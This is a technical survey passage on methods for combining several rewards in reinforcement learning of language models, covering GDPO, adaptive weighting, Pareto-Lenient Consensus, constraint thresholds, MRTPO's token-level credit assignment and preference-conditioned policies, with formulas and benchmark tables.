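*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from failed training runs, reaches a similar conclusion after worse results with GDPO. Its log lists four variants, one with five separate rewards, and none beat a baseline that made the secondary rewards depend on correctness. According to the log, normalising every reward separately diluted the correctness signal. Four runs are weak evidence, especially since one crashed and another ran out of memory, but the advice to make secondary rewards depend on correctness agrees with Liu and colleagues' results.

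### Weights that change during training

GDPO gives a reward the same weight throughout training, even after the model has nearly mastered it. *SAW* argues that this adds noise to the update. In its example, four responses score almost the same on a nearly mastered reward, with chance differences of 0.05. GDPO scales these differences up to 1.41, close to the 1.73 that a real difference on the other reward produces, and the top two responses switch ranks. *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows for GRPO that the lower limit on the noise in a prompt's update rises as the variance of the reward shrinks. GDPO normalizes each reward by its own standard deviation, so each reward can add such noise.

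SAW adjusts the weights using the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of a reward across the batch divided by its mean:

$$\mathrm{CV}_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k}, \qquad w_k = K\,\frac{\mathrm{CV}_k}{\sum_{l}\mathrm{CV}_l}.$$

If two rewards are each scored 0 or 1, and 90% of responses score 1 on the first but only 10% do on the second, the coefficients are 0.33 and 3, and the weights are 0.2 and 1.8. The method gives more weight to the reward that the model seldom earns, even if the model seldom earns it because the verifier is faulty. The coefficient also depends on where the scale starts, so scoring the same responses 1 or 2 instead of 0 or 1 lowers it.

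In the tool-calling test, adding SAW to GDPO raised accuracy from 33.82% to 34.02% on the smaller model and from 35.58% to 36.62% on the larger. In a second test, models summarized Reddit posts, and a Gemini model, which also supplied the training rewards, scored the summaries out of 20 for quality and conciseness. The untrained model scored 14.69, GRPO 18.20, GDPO 18.80 and GDPO with SAW 19.07. These gains are modest, but SAW adds less than 3% to training time. The alternative it was tested against, which computes a separate gradient for each reward, added 159% to 189%.

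Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, reduce a reward's weight as its average approaches its maximum. Their method, SA-MRPO, replaces $w_k$ with $w_k(1-s_k)^\gamma$, where $s_k$ is the batch average of reward $k$, rescaled so that its lowest possible value is 0 and its highest is 1. With $\gamma = 0.5$, a format reward averaging 0.96 keeps a fifth of its weight, and a correctness reward averaging 0.36 keeps four fifths. With $\gamma = 0$, the method is GDPO.

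They compared several methods on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, using rewards for correctness and for staying well under 2,048 tokens. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics tests, how much that average varied between training runs, and accuracy on AIME alone.

| Method | Average accuracy | AIME | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 47.8% | 50.0% | 2,212 |
| GRPO | 33.2 ± 0.7% | 8.3% | 834 |
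| GDPO | 42.6 ± 1.0% | 22.2% | 487 |
| SAW | 47.4 ± 1.7% | 25.6% | 855 |
| SA-MRPO, $\gamma = 0.75$ | 49.9 ± 2.1% | 28.3% | 856 |

GDPO clearly beat GRPO here, with answers little more than half as long. SAW and SA-MRPO were more accurate than GDPO but used about 75% more tokens, so part of their gain comes from favoring accuracy over short answers, which a lower fixed weight on length might also have achieved. At equal length, SA-MRPO's lead over SAW is barely larger than the variation between runs. DVAO and GD²PO, two other 2026 adaptations of GDPO, did worse than GDPO, at 40.0% and 39.5%. All the trained models scored far below the untrained one on AIME. It is surprising that the untrained model scored so high, because the test cut answers off at 4,096 tokens and Liu and colleagues found that most of this model's AIME answers ran longer than 4,000.

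*JudgePanel* (2026) makes a seemingly opposite complaint about GDPO. It says that a reward the model has mastered contributes nothing, because all responses score the same, and that fixed weights can't shift its share to harder rewards. Both complaints can be true. If all responses to a prompt score exactly the same, the normalised reward is zero, but if one score differs slightly, GDPO inflates the difference.

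Some changes to the normalisation leave the balance between rewards the same. *CorrGRPO* (2026) accounts for correlations between rewards, but when applied to GDPO's batch step, it multiplies every advantage in the batch by the same number. This changes the size of the update but not its direction.

Adaptive weights make the developer's settings harder to interpret. SAW lets developers set fixed priorities, but it multiplies them by its own weights, which change with every batch. For example, doubling the priority on safety only doubles whatever weight SAW assigns to safety in that batch.

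### When the objectives' gradients conflict

Each objective has its own gradient, the direction in which a small change of the model's parameters would improve it fastest. If the angle between two gradients is more than 90 degrees, a small step along one makes the other objective worse. For example, a model with two parameters might have the gradients $g_1 = (3, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-1, 1)$, which sum to $(2, 1)$. A small step in that direction changes the first objective in proportion to $(2,1)\cdot(3,0) = 6$ and the second in proportion to $(2,1)\cdot(-1,1) = -1$. The second objective gets worse because the larger gradient, $g_1$, dominates the sum.

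Multiple-gradient descent looks for a direction that improves every objective. It takes the shortest vector among all weighted averages of the gradients, which here is about $(0.18, 0.71)$. A step in this direction improves both objectives equally, by 0.53 on the same scale. GAPO (2025) applies this idea to language models. When the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, the shortest average is zero and training stops.

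Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compromise*, argue that such a stop can be premature. Reaching a better policy may require letting one objective get worse for a while, and a method that never accepts a loss can't do that. A weighted sum can also stall when the gains and losses cancel.

### Pareto-Lenient Consensus

Tan and colleagues' method, Pareto-Lenient Consensus (PLC), reduces the penalty for a loss on one objective when the others gain. It works with PPO and uses a value model with one output per objective, so each token gets a separate advantage $A_t^k$ for each objective $k$. Separate advantages alone change little, because with accurate value estimates, adding the weighted advantages gives the same result as computing one advantage from the weighted rewards. PLC gets a different result because it changes the advantages before adding them.

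1. For each token, PLC separates the objectives with positive advantages from those with negative ones.
2. For each losing objective $k$, it adds up the advantages of all the others, in proportion to their weights:

$$S_t^{-k} = \sum_{j\ne k} \frac{w_j}{\lVert \mathbf{w}_{-k}\rVert}\, A_t^j ,$$

where $\lVert \mathbf{w}_{-k}\rVert$ is the length of the vector of the other weights.

3. If this surplus is positive, PLC multiplies the loss by a mask between 0 and 1:

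$$m_t^k = \frac{2}{1+\exp\!\big(S_t^{-k}/\tau\big)} .$$

In all other cases the mask is 1. The temperature $\tau$ sets how quickly the mask falls as the surplus grows.

4. PPO then uses the combined advantage $\sum_k w_k\, m_t^k A_t^k$.

The next table shows some invented advantages for helpfulness and harmlessness, with weights of 0.5 and $\tau = 0.5$.

| Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weighted sum | Mask on harmlessness | PLC |
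|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1.0 | −0.8 | +0.10 | 0.24 | +0.40 |
| +0.6 | −0.8 | −0.10 | 0.46 | +0.11 |
| +0.1 | −0.8 | −0.35 | 0.90 | −0.31 |

In the second row, the loss is larger than the gain. A weighted sum would make this token less probable, but PLC makes it more probable.

The mask depends on how much the other objectives gain, not on how much objective $k$ loses, so a loss of 3.0 in the second row would also get a mask of 0.46. At $\tau = 0.05$, a gain of only 0.2 would shrink the loss of 0.8 to 0.03. With two objectives, the weight also cancels out of the surplus formula, so a developer who puts 90% of the weight on harmlessness gets the same mask as one who puts 10% on it. The weights still count in the final sum, but this rule is risky for a quality such as safety.

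PLC also has no mechanism to make a loss in any reward temporary. Tan and colleagues prove that the masks return to 1 and training settles, but they assume that the advantages shrink towards zero during training. They acknowledge that the leniency might stay active for a long time when training is noisy, and suggest phasing it out on a schedule.

### What PLC achieved

Tan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data with equal weights. DeepSeek-V3.2 then scored the answers from 0 to 10. Two of the baselines, Rewarded Soups and RiC, avoid joint training on a weighted sum. Rewarded Soups averages the parameters of models trained on one reward each, and RiC writes the desired scores into the prompt.

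| Method | Helpful | Harmless | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 4.03 | 8.33 | 6.18 |
| RiC | 4.41 | 8.56 | 6.49 |
| GAPO | 5.18 | 8.87 | 7.03 |
| Best model trained on a single reward | 5.79 | 8.47 | 7.13 |
| PLC | 5.71 | 9.28 | 7.49 |

PLC was ahead of GAPO on both qualities, and the order was the same on a 1-billion-parameter model. The test used 500 prompts, so PLC's lead is unlikely to be due to the choice of prompts, but the table doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. A model trained on only one of the rewards also beat all three other methods on average, so these weren't very strong baselines. The closest comparison is PLC without its mask, which amounts to an ordinary weighted sum. Its rewards levelled off well below those of full PLC during training.

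To see whether the weights control the outcome, Tan and colleagues trained models with six pairs of weights, from 0.1 and 0.9 to 0.9 and 0.1. On BeaverTails, a dataset of safety-related questions, the PLC models' scores covered a range of 1.4, compared with 0.6 for RiC, so changing the weights had a larger effect with PLC. However, PLC needs a separate training run for each pair of weights, unlike methods that give the model the weights as an input.

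Preference compliance, the measure of how closely the results follow the weights, is less convincing. It is the cosine of the angle between the vector of weights and the vector of scores, and it stayed above 0.9 for PLC. But a model that ignored the weights and always had equal positive scores on both objectives would average 0.90 over those six settings. Adding a constant to a reward model's scores also changes the cosine, although such a constant has no meaning.

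The temperature can shift the balance between objectives as much as a weight might. In a test with fixed weights, humour scored 0.97 and helpfulness 1.71 at $\tau = 0.01$, but humour scored 1.69 and helpfulness 0.83 at $\tau = 0.05$. The total was lowest at $\tau = 0.5$, which Tan and colleagues list as their standard setting, out of the five values they tried. A developer would have to tune the temperature and the weights together.

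### Thresholds instead of weights

A developer often knows what counts as good enough on one quality but not how to price it against another. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, builds an alignment method for this case. Multi-Objective Preference Optimization maximises one primary objective while keeping every other objective above a threshold that the developer can adjust. If $J_k$ is the average score on objective $k$ and $b_k$ its threshold, the problem is

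$$\max_\pi\; J_1(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_k(\pi)\ge b_k \;\text{ for } k = 2,\dots,K .$$

In the opening example, raising the weight on accuracy made the best choice jump from model B (accuracy 0.40, brevity 0.80) to model A (accuracy 0.90, brevity 0.30). If the developer instead asks for the highest accuracy with an average brevity of at least 0.50, the best solution uses A for 60% of prompts and B for 40%, which gives an accuracy of 0.70. Raising the threshold to 0.60 lowers the accuracy to 0.60. The result changes smoothly with the threshold because the developer sets the required brevity directly.

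Training must still find a trade-off that meets the threshold. A common approach gives each constraint a weight that rises while the score is below the threshold and falls once it is above. Like SAW, this changes the weights during training, but towards a target the developer has chosen. Agnihotri notes that such methods often satisfy their constraints poorly or oscillate. His algorithm uses repeated closed-form updates, and he reports that it scales to models with billions of parameters and isn't very sensitive to its settings.

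Thresholds also have drawbacks. A model gets no credit for exceeding one, even when a little more safety would barely reduce helpfulness. If no policy can meet a threshold, the problem has no solution, whereas a weighted sum always has a best policy. And because the constraint applies to an average, a model can satisfy a safety threshold with many harmless answers and a few very harmful ones. By contrast, a conditioned reward applies its threshold to every response, so a wrong answer can't earn the length reward however accurate the other answers are.

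## MRTPO: sending each reward to the tokens it concerns

GDPO normalises each reward separately, but adds up the advantages and gives every token the same sum. Suppose a model writes a database query in the required format but selects the wrong column. If the credit for the format outweighs the penalty for the wrong result, the update makes every token more probable, including the wrong column. S2T-RLHF and DATC would not prevent this, because each spreads a single advantage over the response, so every token's share has the same sign.

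Multi-Reward-to-Token Policy Optimization (MRTPO), by Zhai and colleagues, computes an advantage for each reward, as GDPO does, but distributes each advantage over the tokens separately. Every verifier still gives one score per response, so the rewards are response-level and only the advantages are token-level. MRTPO gets its token weights from the policy's predictions, whereas TOLE trained a small network to set them.

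### Replaying a response

A verifier checks a response against some information, such as a reference answer or a stated requirement. MRTPO measures how much this information changes the policy's predictions at each token:

1. The policy writes a group of responses to each prompt, the verifiers score them, and GDPO's normalisation gives an advantage $A_k$ for each reward $k$.
2. The algorithm adds all the verifiers' information to the prompt as text. For a database query, the text states the required format, quotes any error message from the database and gives the reference query.
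3. For each reward, it makes a second version of the prompt that leaves out only that verifier's information.
4. It runs the policy over the existing response after each version of the prompt. This replay generates no new text. It gives the probabilities of every possible next token at each position, $p_t$ with the information and $p_t^{\setminus k}$ without it.
5. The relevance of token $t$ to reward $k$ is the Jensen-Shannon distance between the two sets of probabilities:

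$$q_{k,t} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2\ln 2}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t\,\|\,m_t) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t^{\setminus k}\,\|\,m_t)\Big]},\qquad m_t = \tfrac12\big(p_t + p_t^{\setminus k}\big).$$

6. The algorithm divides each relevance score by the response's average $\bar q_k$ to get a weight:

$$w_{k,t} = (1-\beta) + \beta\,\frac{q_{k,t}}{\bar q_k}.$$

7. Each token's advantage is $\sum_k A_k w_{k,t}$, which the algorithm divides by a standard deviation for the whole batch before the usual clipped update.

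The distance in step 5 ranges from 0, when the information changes nothing, to 1, when the two sets of probabilities don't overlap. When a table name has only one alternative, and the information raises the name's probability from 0.1 to 0.9, the distance is 0.73. A rise from 0.5 to 0.6 gives a distance of 0.09.

The weights in step 6 average 1 over the response, so each reward keeps the same average advantage as under GDPO. The setting $\beta$ (not the weight on the KL penalty) is the share of the advantage that is distributed by relevance, and the rest is split evenly. Zhai and colleagues use $\beta = 0.5$ throughout, so every token gets at least half of what it would get under an even split.

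Step 3 removes one verifier's information from a full prompt instead of adding it to a bare one. Zhai and colleagues chose this because a comparison with the bare prompt would also include the effect of having more text. When a user's instructions already contain the requirements, the full version is the original prompt, and each of the other versions omits one requirement.

The weights depend only on relative distances, so they redistribute half of the advantage across tokens even when the information hardly affects any prediction. The weights may then mostly reflect noise.

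### Four tokens and two rewards

Suppose a response has four tokens: an opening tag, "SELECT", "DISTINCT" and a wrong column name. Its format advantage is +1.0, and its execution advantage, which is based on whether the query returns the right result, is −0.5. In token order, the relevance scores are 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 for format, and 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5 for execution. Both sets average 0.2, so at $\beta = 0.5$ a score of 0.5 gives a weight of $0.5 + 0.5\times 2.5 = 1.75$ and a score of 0.1 gives 0.75.

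| Token | Format weight | Execution weight | GDPO | MRTPO | MRTPO with cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| opening tag | 1.75 | 0.75 | +0.5 | +1.375 | +1.303 |
| SELECT | 0.75 | 0.75 | +0.5 | +0.375 | +0.385 |
| DISTINCT | 0.75 | 0.75 | +0.5 | +0.375 | +0.385 |
| wrong column | 0.75 | 1.75 | +0.5 | −0.125 | −0.074 |

All the figures are calculated before dividing by the batch's standard deviation. GDPO reinforces the wrong column as much as the tag, while MRTPO slightly discourages the wrong column, even though half of the format credit is still spread evenly across all tokens. If the execution advantage were −1.0, GDPO's sum would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the response, while MRTPO would give +1.0, 0, 0 and −1.0 before the cap.

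The cap limits how much advantage moves between tokens. Let $S$ be a response's even advantage and $R_t$ what the weights add to it or take from it at token $t$, which here is +0.875, −0.125, −0.125 and −0.625. The algorithm multiplies every $R_t$ in the batch by

$$s = \min\left(1,\ \sqrt{\frac{\sum S^2}{\sum R_t^2}}\,\right),$$

where both sums run over all tokens in the batch. If the example were the whole batch, the sums would be 1.0 and 1.1875 and $s$ would be 0.918, which gives the last column of the table. In a real batch, $s$ depends on the other responses too, so this one might keep its full reallocation or lose more of it.

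The paper's main text describes the cap as a limit on each token, but the formula limits only an average over the batch. After the cap, the opening tag still gains 0.80, more than its even advantage of 0.5. $\beta$ starts at 0 and rises to 0.5 over the first ten training steps.

### Database queries

Zhai and colleagues first trained two Qwen2.5-Coder models to turn questions into queries in SQL, the standard database language. The three rewards, each 0 or 1, were based on the format, whether the query ran without an error and whether it returned the same result as the reference query. The table gives accuracy averaged over six test sets, with the standard deviation over three training runs.

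| Method | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 53.88% | 69.28% |
| GRPO | 65.37 ± 1.18% | 70.93 ± 0.32% |
| GDPO | 67.32 ± 1.66% | 71.55 ± 0.27% |
| MRTPO | 68.60 ± 0.15% | 73.15 ± 0.19% |
| GDPO with SAW | 65.92 ± 0.93% | 72.24 ± 0.35% |
| MRTPO with SAW | 68.96 ± 0.19% | 73.41 ± 0.35% |

On the 7-billion-parameter model, MRTPO's lead of 1.6 points over GDPO is several times the variation between runs. On the smaller model, its lead of 1.3 points is less than the standard deviation of GDPO's runs, so three runs aren't enough to establish it. MRTPO also did worse than GDPO on one of the smaller model's six test sets, BIRD (46.26% to 47.13%). SAW changes how much each reward counts, while MRTPO changes which tokens receive it, so the two can be used together. The combination had the highest average on both models.

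### Instructions with many requirements

In the second task, each prompt contained five to thirteen requirements that a program could check, such as ending with a given phrase or using three bullet points. Each requirement had its own reward. The table gives averages and standard deviations over five training runs. The IFEval, IFBench and AdvancedIF scores are the share of responses that met every requirement.

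| Test | Qwen3-4B, GDPO | Qwen3-4B, MRTPO | Qwen2.5-7B, GDPO | Qwen2.5-7B, MRTPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 85.52 ± 0.52% | 85.66 ± 1.20% | 81.91 ± 1.30% | 81.98 ± 0.78% |
| IFBench | 36.39 ± 1.59% | 38.76 ± 1.53% | 35.70 ± 2.63% | 38.87 ± 1.96% |
| MulDimIF | 62.88 ± 2.83% | 65.37 ± 1.33% | 55.33 ± 1.58% | 53.50 ± 1.72% |
| AdvancedIF | 38.91 ± 0.43% | 39.39 ± 0.61% | 26.13 ± 0.90% | 26.18 ± 0.52% |
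| Average of seven measures | 61.37 ± 0.77% | 62.54 ± 0.32% | 56.67 ± 0.77% | 57.36 ± 0.63% |

The largest consistent gains, of 2.4 and 3.2 points, came on IFBench, whose types of requirement do not occur in the training data. But on MulDimIF, the 7-billion-parameter model lost 1.8 points and fell below plain GRPO (55.19%). Its higher average came entirely from IFBench, which supplies two of the seven measures. On the other five, MRTPO averaged about a third of a point below GDPO.

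The IFBench gain on this model also depends on $\beta$. With $\beta$ at 0.25 and 0.75, Zhai and colleagues got scores of 35.83% and 36.08%, hardly above GDPO's 35.70%. But on database queries, a single run at each of the three $\beta$ settings beat GDPO's average.

Zhai and colleagues say that MRTPO helps more when a response has more rewards, because assigning rewards evenly then gives each token more unrelated credit. The reasoning is plausible, but only the IFBench results support it. MRTPO raised the overall averages by 1.2 and 0.7 points on this task, but by 1.3 and 1.6 on database queries, which had only three rewards.

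### Tool calls: faster learning, similar results

The tool-calling task used the same kinds of format and correctness reward as Liu and colleagues' experiment. MRTPO and GDPO reached similar final accuracy on version 4 of the Berkeley leaderboard. On the standard questions, MRTPO scored 80.05 ± 1.00% and GDPO 79.30 ± 1.69% with a 1.5-billion-parameter model; with a 3-billion-parameter model, they scored 82.55 ± 1.17% and 82.42 ± 0.50%. On the "live" questions, MRTPO led by 1.6 points with the smaller model and 0.7 points with the larger one.

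The smaller model learned the format much faster with MRTPO. After ten training steps, it produced the required format on 97% of the leaderboard's questions with MRTPO, 2% with GDPO and 4% with GRPO. The typical run took 13 steps to reach a training format reward of 0.8 with MRTPO, 19 with GDPO and 34 with GRPO. The format verifier checks only a few tags, so spreading its reward evenly over all tokens puts most of the signal on tokens that don't affect the format.

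With MRTPO, the 7-billion-parameter model passed GDPO's final accuracy on database queries after 60 of 100 steps. Each step takes 10% to 20% longer because of the replays. MRTPO replays a response for a reward only if that reward varies within the group, since otherwise the advantage is zero. This left 12% to 21% of response-reward pairs to replay.

### Does the placement cause the gain?

MRTPO and GDPO use the same rewards, the same normalised advantage for each reward and the same average advantage per response. Earlier comparisons held less constant. Fine-Grained RLHF's question-answering test changed the number and type of rewards, and Yin and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each granularity. RTO's test with all rewards on the last token kept the total fixed, but PPO's value model then had to estimate the credit for earlier tokens. GRPO-style training has no value model,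 so MRTPO's weights alone create the differences between tokens.

Two other differences between MRTPO and GDPO remain. MRTPO's uneven advantages can make the whole update larger, because the cap allows the mean squared advantage to reach twice its value under GDPO. Replay also uses the text of the reference answer, which GDPO uses only to compute a reward. To test whether the size of the update explained the gain, Zhai and colleagues shuffled MRTPO's weights among the tokens of each response, keeping the same values but assigning them to different tokens, and the gain disappeared. They also replayed all the rewards together to get one set of weights for the summed advantage.

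*CoCA* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports similar tests of a very similar method. The method also gives each criterion its own signed advantage and uses the Jensen-Shannon measure to assign it to tokens, but it adds only the two criteria with the largest advantages to the bare prompt, one at a time. The criteria come from rubrics, lists of what a good answer should contain, and a language model judges whether a response meets them. The table compares four ways to assign the advantages, using Zhai and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model on database queries and Zhu and colleagues' Qwen3-8B on seven tests of medicine and science.

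| Assignment | Database queries | Medicine and science |
|---|---|---|
| Same advantage for every token | 71.55% | 60.3% |
| One set of token weights for all rewards | 72.56% | 61.7% |
| Separate token weights for each reward | 73.15% | 64.5% |
| Separate weights, shuffled | 71.03% | 53.1% |

The order is the same in both experiments. On database queries, one shared set of weights achieves about three fifths of the gain, while in medicine and science most of the gain comes from separate weights. Shuffling did far more damage in Zhu and colleagues' test, where the trained model was worse than the untrained one (55.3%), possibly because their weights have no fixed minimum, whereas MRTPO gives every token at least half of an even share.

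MRTPO also improved results on criteria that need judgement. In about half of responses, the overall advantage had the opposite sign to that of at least one criterion. Assigning the overall advantage evenly across tokens then pushes some tokens the wrong way for that criterion. MRTPO raised the share of initially unmet medical criteria that the model learned to meet from 36.7% to 46.3%, and cut the share of initially met criteria that it stopped meeting from 10.8% to 8.6%. The same language model judged the answers in training and in the main tests, which could favour answers suited to that judge. But accuracy also rose on two sets of exam questions with known answers, from 73.8% to 77.6% on MedQA and from 51.6% to 54.4% on GPQA-Diamond.

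### Where the credit goes

For many requirements, the part of the response that the checking program reads is known in advance, so Zhai and colleagues could test whether the replay finds that part. They replayed 192 responses from each of two models. The table gives the figures for Qwen2.5-7B's responses that met the requirement.

| Requirement | Share of tokens in the part checked | Share of the replay distance there |
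|---|---|---|
| End with a given phrase | 4.4% | 39.6% |
| Include a title | 3.2% | 24.5% |
| Include a keyword | 2.7% | 8.6% |
| Use bullet points | 86.3% | 89.4% |
| All requirements that were met | 10.1% | 27.6% |

At $\beta = 0.5$, an end phrase with these figures would get 22% of the reward's advantage, compared with 4.4% under GDPO. The replay therefore locates the relevant tokens much better than chance. Yet for an average requirement, more than 70% of the distance falls on other tokens. Some of that may be useful, since earlier words can prepare for a later phrase, but some may be noise.

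When a response leaves out required text, the relevance tends to move to where that text should have been. For example, if the required quotation marks are missing, the first token becomes relevant.

In tool calling, the correctness reward's distance falls mostly on the reasoning about which call to make. Function names and standard punctuation, which correct and incorrect calls share, get about a fifth of what an even split would give them. This is sensible if the model chooses the call in its reasoning, but nobody has marked which words were responsible.

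*V-Rubrics* (2026) locates each reward more directly. Its verifier returns the sentence that supports each judgement, when it can, and the criterion's advantage goes only to tokens up to the end of that sentence. This excludes later text, which can't have caused the judgement. MRTPO's weights also cover tokens after the evidence.

### Training a model to find the relevant tokens

*Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) trains a separate network, called a discriminator, to find the tokens relevant to each requirement. The discriminator takes a prompt, one requirement and a response, and estimates the probability that each token in the response is relevant. A strong language model supplied the training labels by marking the relevant passages. To get responses that break a requirement, the researchers either had a language model make small changes to good responses or left the requirement out of the prompt.

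During reinforcement learning, each token's reward for a requirement is its relevance probability, made positive if the response met the requirement and negative if it did not. The algorithm normalises these rewards over the tokens of that response, averages them over the requirements and adds half of the result to the ordinary response-level advantage.

This normalisation has a different effect from MRTPO's. Suppose four tokens have relevance probabilities of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. If the response met the requirement, their token-level advantages are +1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. If it did not, the signs flip, and the three less relevant tokens get a positive advantage. When every response in the group meets the requirement, the tokens still get the first set of values, whereas MRTPO's advantage for that requirement would be zero.

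The method nevertheless improved results. With Qwen3-4B and a response-level reward for meeting every requirement, IFEval rose from 82.99% to 85.21%, IFBench from 32.99% to 34.69% and MulDimIF from 74.25% to 76.75%. The quality of the labels mattered. A discriminator trained on simpler labels scored 30.95% on IFBench, lower than when the reward was spread evenly across tokens, and random weights reduced the IFEval score to 70.43%.

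Running the discriminator added 8.5% to the GPU time of reinforcement learning, less than MRTPO's replays add to a step, but that figure excludes labelling the data and training the discriminator. The discriminator can also miss errors caused by omitted text. In one example, a response had to start with "My Answer:" but started with "Answer:", and the relevance scores were low throughout. Zhai and colleagues did not test MRTPO against this method, and the two papers' scores aren't comparable because their training data and test settings differ.

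### CoRT: one replay for the whole rubric

*CoRT* avoids the discriminator by replaying each response with and without the whole list of criteria. At each position, it compares only the probability of the token the policy wrote. It turns the differences into bounded positive weights and uses them to distribute GRPO's single advantage across the response's tokens. This takes one additional pass per response, regardless of the number of criteria.

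Zhu and colleagues point out that CoRT is limited because it gives every token's advantage the same sign. In the four-token example, the total is +0.5, so CoRT could reinforce the wrong column less than the tag but could not discourage it. A token that matters to one criterion also gets more of the advantage from other criteria.

The evidence on CoRT conflicts. Its developers report an average gain of 4.4 points over GRPO, but Zhai and colleagues found it slightly worse than GRPO, averaging 60.84% against GRPO's 61.12% on Qwen3-4B and 56.36% against 56.54% on Qwen2.5-7B. On medicine and science, Zhu and colleagues found 60.7% for CoRT and 60.3% for the standard method. Zhai's and Zhu's groups both used CoRT as a baseline for their own methods, so they had less reason to tune it than its developers did.

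The measure of change also seems to matter. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the Jensen-Shannon measure in their method with the change in the written token's log probability, the average fell from 64.5% to 54.2%.

### Sensitive tokens can be unimportant

All the replay methods assume that tokens whose predictions change deserve more credit. He, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit*, found evidence against this in long mathematical solutions. They replayed each of 400 solutions twice, once after telling the model that the solution was correct and once after telling it that the solution was wrong. Of the tokens whose probability changed noticeably both times, more than 91% moved in the same direction in both replays. The largest changes fell on replaceable words such as "Wait", "But" and "Therefore", while numbers and operators hardly changed.

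They then gave sensitive tokens up to a fifth less credit. This beat GRPO on all five mathematics tests with both models. On the 2025 AIME problems, for example, Qwen3-1.7B scored 43.6%, compared with 36.7% under GRPO. Giving these tokens slightly more credit also improved on GRPO, but by a smaller margin, and giving them much more helped little. Reducing their credit by half or more made training collapse.

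These results give reason for caution about MRTPO but don't refute it. MRTPO's information is usually more specific than a verdict, and both of its prompts contain extra text. However, He and colleagues got the same pattern when they supplied correct and incorrect reference solutions. MRTPO's experiments limited responses to 4,096 tokens or fewer during training, and none involved long mathematical reasoning.

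The direction of a change is an even weaker guide. In another test, He and colleagues used it to set the sign of the advantage for the most sensitive tokens. This reversed the sign for only about 1.5% to 5% of tokens, but training collapsed within about 30 updates. *Using Experience Twice* (2026) adds a multiple of the change in log probability to GRPO's advantage, so the direction of the change can affect whether a token becomes more or less probable. MRTPO uses only the size of the change and takes the direction of the update from the verifier.

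### Conflicting rewards and weights

The rewards in MRTPO's experiments are compatible. A query can have the right format, run without errors and return the right result, so a policy can improve on all three. Other rewards, such as helpfulness and harmlessness or detail and brevity, can conflict, and they often concern the same words. In that case, sending each reward to the tokens it concerns doesn't resolve the conflict, and the advantages still have to be added.

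MRTPO also requires information that a developer can write down and remove. Zhai and colleagues note that a length reward has no such information, so it would still have to be assigned evenly across tokens. A reward model for overall preference produces only a number, with no reference answer or error message to remove. A developer could use a general instruction such as "be helpful" instead, but that might change predictions throughout the response. The rubrics in Zhu and colleagues' experiments handle some cases between exact checks and subjective qualities, because each criterion states what the judge should look for.

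Neither paper tests whether a user can steer the result by changing the weights on the objectives. MRTPO's formula includes these weights, since GDPO multiplies each advantage by a weight before adding them up, but Zhai and colleagues set all the weights to 1 except in the runs where SAW adjusts them. Zhu and colleagues take the points for each criterion from the rubrics and don't vary them.

Changing a reward's weight might have a different effect when rewards go to different tokens. In the four-token example, doubling the weight on execution makes GDPO's total zero, which removes the signal for format as well. Under MRTPO, before the cap, the opening tag still gets +1.0 and the wrong column gets −1.0. If two rewards are compatible, a higher weight on one might therefore mainly speed up learning on its tokens, without lowering the other reward.

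## One model for many weightings: policies that receive the weights as input

MRTPO's main experiments use one fixed set of weights, so a user who prefers another balance would need another training run. Multi-objective RLHF, the standard method, also trains a separate model for each weighting, using a fixed weighted sum of the rewards. With weights in steps of 0.1, two objectives allow 11 weightings, three allow 66 and five allow 1,001. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) trained all 11 models for one pair of objectives, which took 102 hours on an A100 graphics processor, or about nine hours per model.

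Rewarded Soups, a method from 2023, reduces the number of training runs to one per objective. It starts from a single fine-tuned model, trains one copy on each reward, and then averages the copies' parameters in the proportions the user wants:

$$\theta(\mathbf{w}) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\theta_k .$$

If a parameter is 0.2 in the helpful copy and 0.6 in the harmless one, a user who puts 75% of the weight on helpfulness gets a value of 0.3. The method relies on the assumption that blending parameters also blends behaviour, but no training step optimises the blends.

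A preference-conditioned policy, $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t,\mathbf{w})$, is a single model that takes the weights as part of its input, usually as text before the prompt, and is trained on many weightings at once. Lee and colleagues' version, which accepts instructions such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", took nine hours to train, as long as one model with fixed weights.

### Measuring the front and the control

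Such a model can be evaluated on the quality of the trade-offs it can reach and, separately, on whether it produces the one the user asked for.

Researchers usually answer the first question with the hypervolume, the size of the region that a set of policies dominates, measured from a chosen reference point. In the opening example, model A scores 0.90 on accuracy and 0.30 on brevity, and model B scores 0.40 and 0.80. Measured from (0, 0), A dominates a rectangle of area 0.27 and B one of area 0.32. The rectangles overlap by 0.12, so the hypervolume is 0.47. Adding a third policy at (0.60, 0.50) extends the region by a square of area 0.04, which raises the hypervolume to 0.51.

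The reference point affects how large an improvement looks. Measured from (−1, −1), the same third policy raises the hypervolume from 3.17 to 3.21, a gain of 1% instead of 9%. Hypervolume also doesn't depend on which weighting produced which point, so a model would score just as well if it wrote its most accurate answers when asked for brevity and its briefest when asked for accuracy.

A test of control has to compare the weights with the results. The basic requirement is that raising an objective's weight raises its average reward. A perfectly trained weighted sum can't fail this test, leaving aside the KL penalty. Let $(J_1, J_2)$ be the best average rewards at weight $w$ on the first objective, and $(J_1', J_2')$ those at a higher weight $w'$. Each pair has the higher weighted sum at its own weight, and adding the two inequalities gives

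$$(w'-w)\big[(J_1'-J_1)-(J_2'-J_2)\big]\ge 0 .$$

If the first reward had fallen, the second would have fallen at least as much, and the old policy would still be better at the new weight. A fall in practice therefore points to imperfect training, measurement noise or the effect of the KL penalty.

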